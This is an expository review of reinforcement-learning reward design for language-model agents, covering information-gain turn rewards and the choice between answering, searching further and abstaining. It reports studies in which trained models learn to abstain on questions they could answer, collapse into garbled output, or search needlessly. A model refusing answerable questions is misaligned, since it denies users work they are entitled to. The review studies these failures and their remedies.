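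Rewarding the change in log-probability gives a lot of weight to changes in very small probabilities. A rise from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand gets a reward of 2.30 nats, more than a rise from 5% to 20%, though the agent would still almost never give the right answer. *A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes IGPO, a 2025 method for search agents that uses the change in probability instead. Its reward would be 0.15 for the rise from 5% to 20%, 0.60 for a rise from 20% to 80%, and almost nothing for the rise from one in a million. To keep long answers comparable with short ones, IGPO averages the log-probabilities over the answer's tokens before converting back to a probability.

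The two methods also differ in which model supplies the probability. IGPO uses the policy. If the policy updates badly, a good reply hardly changes its probability for the right answer, so the question that prompted the reply again gets little credit. Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, uses the frozen reference model, which rewards evidence that would help the reference model even if the policy can't yet use it. If the reference model updates reasonably well, this can stop the policy's poor updating from leading to poor questions, though it doesn't directly teach the policy to update.

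### What CIGPO prevented

Dou trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. The agent could take up to three turns, choosing evidence passages to read before answering. Plain GRPO rewarded the overlap between the final answer and the correct one (F1, from 0 to 1), or gave −2 if the output broke the required format. CIGPO also rewarded the information gain from each reading turn, with a weight that rose from 0.1 to 0.3. It normalised these gains separately from the final reward because their scales are very different. The untrained model had an F1 of 0.252.

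| Step | GRPO F1 | GRPO format errors (%) | GRPO attempts that read evidence (%) | CIGPO F1 | CIGPO format errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.430 | 21.1 | 97.4 | 0.429 | 31.5 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 90.5 | 96.2 | 0.432 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.000 | 100 | 0 | 0.471 | 6.6 |
| 200 | 0.000 | 100 | 0 | 0.518 | 12.3 |

By the end of the GRPO run, every attempt earned −2, so all the advantages were zero. Each group had only two attempts, which made ties likely. Information gain can still differ between two attempts with the same final reward, which is why, according to Dou, CIGPO avoided the deadlock.

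Equal rewards explain why the GRPO policy did not recover after it collapsed, but they don't explain the collapse itself. While some attempts still followed the format, they earned more than the others, so training should have favoured them. The training objective also included an entropy bonus, which still changes the policy when advantages are zero and may have helped turn the output into garbled text.

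The GRPO agent's collapse was a different failure from self-locking. At step 100, the agent still read evidence in 96.2% of attempts, but 88.2% of its outputs contained no final answer. At step 50, before the collapse, GRPO and CIGPO had almost the same F1. The experiment shows that a reward for each turn can stabilise one small model trained with very small groups, but it only weakly supports the claim that the reward improved the choice of evidence. CIGPO's rate of exactly correct answers also fell from 24.2% at step 100 to 15.0% at step 200, even as its F1 rose.

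Successful attempts had an average total gain of 4.06 nats, compared with 2.10 for failed ones. A gain of 2.10 nats makes the right answer about eight times as likely under the reference model, so an agent can find useful evidence and still give the wrong answer.

### Credit for a question that prepares the next one

Some questions help only because they lead to a more useful step later. A doctor might ask where a patient has travelled, which barely changes the leading diagnosis, and then order a test for a disease common in that region. CIGPO doesn't pass later gains back to earlier turns, so its information-gain reward gives the travel question almost nothing. IGPO does, with a discount. If the question's own gain is 0, the test's gain is 0.6 and the discount is 0.9, the question gets 0.54 before normalisation. An irrelevant question asked before the same test would also get 0.54, and the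 two can only be told apart by comparing many attempts.

Chen and colleagues identify problems in how IGPO turns gains into advantages. It normalises the gains from all turns together, even though early and late turns happen in different circumstances. If opening questions typically gain 0.3 and third questions 0.05, a below-average opening question that gains 0.2 will score higher than an above-average third question that gains 0.1. The advantage for an earlier turn also includes gains from more subsequent turns, so its size depends on the turn's position in the conversation.

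The A²TGPO method compares each turn only with the same turn in other attempts at the same question. It divides the accumulated gains by the square root of the number of terms, which keeps the result's typical size roughly constant if the gains are independent. It also widens the clipping range for turns with high gains, so that training can change them more. Across three models and seven question-answering benchmarks, it scored higher than existing methods by an average of 1.75 points on questions that combine several facts and 1.69 points on simpler ones. Comparing the same turn across attempts becomes less reliable later in a conversation, as the attempts' contexts diverge. Their measured similarity fell from 0.86 at the first turn to 0.42 at the fifth.

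### When good evidence points the wrong way

Evidence that weakens a leading hypothesis can earn a large reward if the hypothesis is wrong. Suppose the doctor assigns a probability of 70% to flu, 20% to tuberculosis and 10% to pneumonia, and the patient has tuberculosis. A test that rules out flu raises the probability of tuberculosis to 67%, which earns a reward of 1.20 nats.

Misleading results are the difficult case, because a good test can then earn a negative reward. Suppose a patient has tuberculosis and the doctor initially gives it a 70% probability. The test detects tuberculosis in 80% of patients who have it and is correctly negative in 90% of those who don't. A negative result should lower the probability to 34%, which earns −0.72. A positive result raises it to 95% and earns +0.30. For patients with tuberculosis, the average reward is 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.72, or about +0.10.

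If the model that supplies the probabilities updates correctly, this average can't be negative for any question, whichever diagnosis is true. It equals the KL divergence between the distribution of replies expected under the true diagnosis and the distribution expected when the diagnosis is unknown. Good tests therefore get positive credit over many cases, although the credit in a single case can be very noisy. If the model updates incorrectly, the average can be negative.

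Labels that record only the direction of a change have a worse problem. Suppose weak evidence should lower the probability of tuberculosis from 70% to 60%. Tuberculosis is still the more likely diagnosis, so an agent that wrongly raises its confidence in it moves towards the truth in 60% of such cases, while an agent that updates correctly does so in only 40%. A label of +1 for any movement towards the known answer would therefore favour the wrong update. AREW uses such labels in FloDial and the film tasks. Over many cases, they can encourage an agent to become more confident in whatever it already thinks most likely.

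An information-gain reward also needs a known answer, at least during training. Many useful conversations, such as those about choosing a career or exploring an open research question, don't have one. One could instead reward any fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, but then a doctor who went from four equally likely diagnoses to complete certainty would earn 1.39 nats whether she was right or wrong. Even when there is a known answer, the information-gain reward depends on how it is worded. Evidence that makes a model more likely to write "TB" doesn't necessarily make it more likely to write "tuberculosis".

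### Better recovery, but not better single steps

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) independently check the claim that outcome rewards can rise without better individual actions. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on a grid-navigation game (FrozenLake), multi-turn programming (DeepCoder-MT), tool use (BFCL) and database queries (InterCode-SQL), then varied how many turns the agents could take. The table gives Qwen3-8B's pass@8 (%) with a quarter of the maximum turns and with all of them.

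| Task | Base, 25% of turns | GRPO, 25% | BudgetMix, 25% | Base, all turns | GRPO, all | BudgetMix, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 34.0 | 31.9 | 40.8 | 58.5 | 78.0 | 79.6 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 42.8 | 31.5 | 45.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| BFCL | 4.8 | 3.8 | 10.5 | 37.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 29.8 | 27.0 | 33.1 | 40.8 | 49.4 | 50.4 |

Ordinary GRPO beat the base model on every task when all turns were available, but did worse than the base model on every task when only a quarter of them were. To see why, Zhu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the same situations before and after training and compared its next actions. The trained model's action was better in only 46.8% of situations in DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% in FrozenLake. Right after a mistake, those figures were 67.3% and 65.7%. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average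 quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

This agrees with the finding that a rising final reward can hide stagnant or worsening actions. It fits less well with the idea that agents learn to ignore feedback, because these agents became better at recovering from errors. One likely reason is that a failed program or database query produces an error message automatically, whereas a patient reveals a symptom only if the agent asks about it.

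The measure of step quality in programming also doesn't account for the information a step provides. It scores a program by the share of tests it passes, so a rough version submitted to find out what fails would score badly even if the result led directly to a solution. Some of the decline in step quality could therefore come from useful experimentation. That would also explain why the trained agents need more turns, but Zhu and colleagues don't test this possibility.

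The proposed remedy, BudgetMix, randomly varies the turn limit during training and tells the agent how many turns remain. With a quarter of the turns available, it scored 7.5 points higher than full-budget training, averaged across both models, all four tasks and three algorithms. With all the turns available, it did not reduce average performance. A tight limit makes each turn more valuable without anyone having to label the turns.

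Rewarding good steps directly worked only where the quality of a step was easy to measure. In FrozenLake, the researchers could calculate the exact value of every move, and rewarding those values made performance much steadier across turn limits. For BFCL, which has no such exact score, they tried GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts. It performed about as well as ordinary GRPO and didn't fix the weakness under tight turn limits.

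## When to answer, search further or abstain

An agent that has gathered some evidence may still be only 60% sure of its answer. It can give the answer, search again or say "I don't know". Leaving searches aside for now, suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns a, and an error costs c. If the answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p)c

This is more than a when

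p > (a + c)/(1 + c)

If abstaining earns 0, the threshold depends only on c, the penalty for a wrong answer. At c = 0 the threshold is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a positive expected reward. At c = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and at c = 3 when it is more than 75% sure.

The c = 0 case is the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticise in 0-or-1 grading, and a price for errors can reverse it. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions. One abstains on the other 40, and the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. Under 0-or-1 grading the guesser wins by 70 to 60. If each error costs 1, it loses by 40 to 60. Kalai and colleagues note that some exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for errors. They propose that benchmarks do the same, charging t/(1 − t) for an error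 to set a threshold of t. (They print a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

The rule assumes that p is fixed and that its value is available to the model. But during training, p can rise with practice, and the policy learns only from the answers it samples.

### Learning to give up too soon

In a hypothetical example, a policy attempts a question eight times, giving six wrong answers and abstaining twice. The reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of +1.73 and each error −0.58. If the two abstentions were correct answers instead, the advantages would be the same. A smaller penalty wouldn't change them either, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size in a group with only two kinds of outcome.

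Abstaining may be right for now, but it can keep the policy from learning to answer. Suppose 5% of its attempts to answer succeed, and practice could raise that to 80%. If the policy attempts an answer 75% of the time, about 26% of groups of eight responses contain a success to learn from. If it attempts an answer only 10% of the time, about 4% do. Once all eight responses are abstentions, learning on that prompt stops.

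### TruthRL's three-way reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models with this +1, 0, −1 reward, with a second language model as the checker. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it was given retrieved documents. Figures are percentages, and abstentions account for the answers that were neither right nor wrong.

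| Method | CRAG, right | CRAG, wrong | CRAG, abstained | Four-set average, right | Average, wrong | Average, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| RFT | 45.1 | 48.8 | 6.1 | 37.7 | 53.5 | 8.8 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| RLHF | 52.7 | 39.7 | 7.6 | 42.9 | 49.6 | 7.5 |
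| RLKF | 49.5 | 30.6 | 19.9 | 37.0 | 35.4 | 27.6 |
| Two-way reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

R-Tuning and RFT both teach the model to say "I don't know" to questions it failed in all 256 samples before training. R-Tuning trains on that reply alone, while RFT trains on the model's own reasoning leading up to it. RLHF learns from preferences between answers, while RLKF learns from preferences that reflect how consistently the model answers.

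The two-way reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Under GRPO, this produces the same advantages as a 0-or-1 reward. It led to the highest number of correct answers and nearly eliminated abstention, as the decision rule predicts.

On average, TruthRL produced 7.8 points fewer right answers than the two-way reward and 28.9 points fewer wrong ones. About a fifth of the answers it withheld would therefore have been right, well below the 50% at which answering becomes better than abstaining. By this measure, TruthRL wasn't too cautious overall. It lost more right answers where the model knew less. Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 68.5% of questions, and its right answers fell from 28.6% under the two-way reward to 18.6%.

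Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which moves the threshold.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% removed 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones, so about 63% of the removed answers were right. Under the rule, that share should fall between 50% and 75%, so the model seems to have had a usable estimate of its chances of being right. Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward is best, but their main score is right answers minus wrong ones, which is what the neutral reward trains for.

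They attribute the model's restraint to the make-up of the groups. Training encourages abstaining when a group contains only errors and abstentions, but they say it discourages abstaining when the group contains a correct answer. It does so only if right answers outnumber wrong ones. In a group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, each abstention still gets an advantage of +0.71. In their runs, though, abstention did become rarer in groups that contained a correct answer.

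### Signs of the trap

When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model checker with a weaker one based on simple rules, the trained model gave wrong answers to 3.6% of CRAG questions and abstained on practically all the rest, which is the risk described in the illustration. The strict rules probably marked many correct answers as wrong because of how the answers were worded. If a checker accepts only half of the correct answers, a question the model gets right 80% of the time appears to have a 40% success rate, and abstaining earns more reward than answering.

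In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found signs of the trap with a normal checker. They sampled groups of answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Among the groups that affect abstention, those with only errors and abstentions were the most common. Training with the three-way reward on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries, then quickly raised abstention while accuracy fell.

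Their method, also called KARL, gives an abstention a reward of −1, the same as an error, if any attempt in the group is correct, and +1 if none is. In the group with one right answer and five wrong ones, an abstention's advantage becomes −0.38 instead of +0.71. A group with only errors and abstentions gets the same advantages as under the three-way reward, so KARL needs a separate safeguard. This is a first stage of training on a share of the questions with a plain 0-or-1 reward, under which such groups have no effect.

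The next table scores the Llama model by right answers minus wrong ones, in percentage points, which is what the three-way reward pays for.

| Test set | Abstained, three-way (%) | Abstained, KARL (%) | Score, 0-or-1 | Score, three-way | Score, KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 53.6 | 40.6 | 12.6 | 23.4 | 26.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 32.3 | 23.5 | 53.6 | 55.1 | 59.3 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 57.0 | 32.8 | 32.0 | 35.0 | 48.2 |
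| ARC-Challenge (science) | 18.1 | 9.1 | 64.8 | 61.9 | 69.1 |

On every test, KARL scored higher on the three-way reward than the model trained directly on that reward. Direct training therefore fell short of the best policy for the reward, as one would expect if the model gave up too early. The gap was only 2.6 points on NQ, the training subject, but larger on other subjects, where the model's learned abstention transferred poorly. On ARC-Challenge, the three-way model did worse than one that never abstained. The results were worse for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which abstained on 83.0% of NQ questions after three-way training and answered 11.9% correctly, down from 23.0% before training.

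The same reward worked well for Wei and colleagues and less well for Gao and colleagues. On NQ without retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues' Llama model abstained about 25% of the time, while Gao and colleagues' abstained 54% of the time. The two teams trained on different questions and may have used different checkers, and either could explain the difference.

Very cautious behaviour isn't always a training failure. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with GRPO on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions. They varied the reward for abstaining and kept the penalty for an error at 1.

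| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B, right (%) | Granite, abstained (%) | Qwen3-4B, right (%) | Qwen, abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 0 | 60.6 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 7 | 60.0 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 78 | 55.7 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 | 100 | 48.0 | 41 |

Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%. If a model cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, its best policy is to answer every question when its overall accuracy is above the threshold and none when it is below. Granite came close to this, switching abruptly from answering to abstaining between the 37.5% and 50% thresholds. Qwen's accuracy was above every threshold in the table, but its abstentions rose gradually as the threshold increased. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

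The opposite failure, never abstaining, also occurred. On competition mathematics, Granite chose "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its answers before training, and never did after reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining. GRPO can't reinforce an abstention that the policy never samples. After supervised training on examples of abstaining, Granite abstained on 44% of the problems when the reward for abstaining was −0.5 and on 96% when it was 0.

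### Why the KL penalty may not hold the model back

A KL penalty against a reference model that answers nearly everything ought to prevent mass abstention. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, argue that it often won't. In their model of the problem, the policy answers with probability P, which a single logit v controls. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to v is P(1 − P) times the average gain from answering. The gradient of the reverse KL penalty is β times

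P(1 − P)(v − v₀)

where v₀ is the reference model's logit. As P approaches zero, both gradients vanish together.

If the reference model answers 88% of the time, the last expression has a magnitude of about 0.50 at P = 50%, 0.065 at P = 1% and 0.009 at P = 0.1%. The penalty for always abstaining is also small, at 2.12β, or 0.085 when β = 0.04. A forward KL penalty would grow without limit as P fell, which would keep the policy answering at least sometimes.

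In this analysis, the policy collapses only if three conditions hold: answering every question loses reward on average, the questions share parameters that limit how sharply the policy can separate them, and abstaining is one of the policy's actions. If each question had its own logit, the policy would end up close to the decision rule. The average reward rises towards zero during the collapse, so a developer who watches only the reward would see steady improvement.

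GRPO can also change the threshold for answering. When abstention is common, a group of eight responses may contain one answer and seven abstentions. That answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty c for an error is 1, 3 or 9. The policy then learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, even if the developer set c = 3 to require 75% confidence.

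Che and colleagues report that, within ten optimiser steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with an error penalty stopped answering questions it could still solve. Their theorem extending their law from a single logit to whole sequences assumes that answers and refusals depend on separate parameters, but they acknowledge that an ordinary transformer doesn't meet this condition. The theorem therefore suggests why a language model might collapse in this way but doesn't prove that it will.

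### Adding the option to search

Searching is worthwhile if it raises the model's average score by more than the penalty for searching. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores -1, and abstaining scores 0. If the model is 60% sure of an answer, giving it scores 0.2 on average. A search is equally likely to raise its confidence to 90% or lower it to 30%. At 90%, answering scores 0.8 on average. At 30%, answering would score below 0 on average, so the model abstains. The average score after searching is therefore 0.4, and searching is worthwhile if the penalty is less than 0.2.

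If errors aren't penalized, answering earns 0.6 on average with or without this search, unless the search turns up a better answer. So part of the value of a search is that it may show the model it shouldn't answer. A search that can't change the decision has no value, but if searching also carries no penalty, as under a plain correctness reward, running it doesn't lower the model's reward.

If the reward doesn't penalize searching, the model can learn to keep searching indefinitely. If the penalty is too large, the model will guess or abstain when one more query would have found the answer.

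### BAPO: admitting defeat only after trying

Correctness rewards can reduce abstention in search agents too. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version that other researchers had trained with a correctness reward to use search. On 80 questions, accuracy rose from 41.25% to 51.25%, but the rate of "I don't know" responses fell from 18.75% to 3.65%.

BAPO adds 0.5 to the reward for an abstention, but only if no attempt in the group is correct. Suppose any answer is correct with probability p and the other seven attempts in the group are all answers. The average reward for abstaining is then 0.5(1 − p)⁷, which exceeds the average reward for answering, p, only if p is below about 15%. With a fixed reward of 0.5 the threshold would be 50%, so the group condition gives the model much less incentive to abstain.

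This protection depends on the other attempts giving answers. At p = 30%, abstaining earns 0.04 on average if the other seven attempts answer, but 0.5 if they all abstain. Training therefore rewards a policy that already abstains most of the time for continuing to do so. This may be why Liu and colleagues found that the group condition alone still limited accuracy.

Their remedy has two parts. Early in training, BAPO keeps the abstention reward off unless the abstention rate drops below 5%, so the model can still learn to abstain but isn't encouraged to. When validation scores stop improving, BAPO turns the reward on and resamples groups with no correct answer up to twice before treating the question as out of reach. Even then, the reward stays off for any question on which at least half of the attempts give different answers, since the policy may still be exploring. The table shows the effect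 of both parts on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, averaged over four sets of questions that require combining facts. Precision is accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 45.1 | 45.1 | 0 |
| BAPO | 44.8 | 52.8 | 16.8 |
| BAPO without the check for varied answers | 43.3 | 52.0 | 20.4 |
| BAPO without that check or the delay | 37.8 | 56.0 | 35.2 |
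| Fixed reward of 0.5 for abstaining | 30.6 | 62.4 | 53.1 |

BAPO lost almost no accuracy compared with GRPO. With the 7B model, average precision rose by about 6 points and accuracy fell by about 1 point. The delay appears to be the most important safeguard after the group condition.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the 7B BAPO model abstained on the right questions. The GRPO-trained model failed on about 77% of the questions that the BAPO model declined, compared with about 48% of all questions. The abstentions were therefore far from random, but nearly a quarter were on questions that a similar model could answer.

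### SAAS: searching only where it helps

*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite problem, excessive searching. An agent trained on correctness alone was searching at least once in almost every attempt by step 50. Eventually, about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence.

Adding a fixed penalty for searching made matters worse. The agent stopped making searches it needed, and training collapsed around step 250. GRPO may have contributed, because when every answer in a group is wrong, it turns even a tiny penalty into a strong push towards guessing without searching.

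SAAS attempts each question both with and without search, and sets the price according to the results:

- If at least two attempts without search are correct, every search costs α.
- If none is correct without search but at least one is with it, only searches beyond the smallest number used in a correct attempt cost α.
- In all other cases, searching is free.

The search penalty applies only to attempts with a fully correct answer, so skipping searches doesn't raise the reward for a wrong answer. It starts only after validation scores have levelled off, which gives the agent time to learn to search well. SAAS repeats the comparison throughout training because the model's knowledge changes. In one run, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

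The table gives averages over seven question sets. The other three methods also train search agents with reinforcement learning.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy (%) | Searches per question | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2 | 1.47 | 42.9 | 1.25 |
| StepSearch | 38.7 | 1.69 | 47.6 | 1.69 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6 | 1.89 | 49.8 | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 45.8 | 1.13 | 48.7 | 0.97 |

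For the 3B model, penalizing searches from the start lowered accuracy to 40.9%, and using the untrained model to judge whether search was needed lowered it to 42.8%. Both variants searched slightly less than full SAAS.

SAAS may search too little on some questions. On NQ, its 7B model scored 47.8% with 0.74 searches per question, while HiPRAG scored 56.0% with 1.96. The two-success test could be part of the reason. If a model answers a question correctly 25% of the time without searching, eight attempts will include at least two successes about 63% of the time. SAAS would then penalize every search, even if searching would raise the success rate to 80%. The correct attempt with the fewest searches may also have been a lucky guess.

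Neither BAPO nor SAAS handles all three choices of answering, searching further and abstaining. BAPO doesn't penalize individual searches, though it allows at most three, and SAAS doesn't reward abstaining.

### A fixed price or a stated confidence

Training with a fixed penalty for errors builds a single confidence threshold into the model. Suppose a model trained at c = 1 has answers to three questions, with chances of 40%, 60% and 90% of being right. It abstains on the first and answers the other two, without indicating which answer is more likely to be right. This might suit someone playing a quiz, but a pharmacist who needs at least a 75% chance would also receive the 60% answer, and changing the threshold requires retraining the model. *TIAR* varies the reward but has the same limitation.

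*TIAR* (2026) ties the reward for abstaining to the group's success rate, p. The reward is the expected loss that abstaining avoids minus the expected gain it forgoes. If a correct answer scores 1 and an error scores −1, abstaining earns 1 − 2p and answering earns 2p − 1 on average. Abstaining therefore earns more only when p is below 50%, so the threshold stays at 50%.

If the model instead answers every question and states its confidence, the user can choose the threshold. With accurate confidences of 40%, 60% and 90%, the quiz player sees two answers or all three, and the pharmacist sees one. A proper scoring rule can train the model to state accurate confidences, as in RLCR. Che and colleagues recommend this approach, with software hiding answers below the threshold once the model is in use. Because the model attempts every question during training, it can't learn to abstain before it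 has learned the answers. The training signal for the confidence also stays strong when the stated confidence is near 0% or 100%. Under a Brier score, a model that states 0% for an answer with a 60% chance of being right still gets a gradient of 1.2 towards a higher number.

Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model will give false answers if it always answers, but a reader who applies a confidence threshold would not see most of them. A more serious weakness is that the threshold depends on accurate confidence estimates. If a model states 95% confidence in every answer, the pharmacist's 75% threshold removes nothing. A model that is calibrated on the training subject can also be miscalibrated on others.

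Kalai and colleagues suggest a third arrangement, in which the prompt states the confidence threshold and the matching penalty, and the model answers or abstains accordingly. One model could then serve both the quiz player and the pharmacist without reporting its confidence as a number. They call the desired result behavioural calibration, and one can test it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds. Training a model this way with GRPO could run into the distortion that Che and colleagues describe, because thresholds of 75% and 90% would produce the same advantages whenever a group contained one answer and the rest were abstentions.
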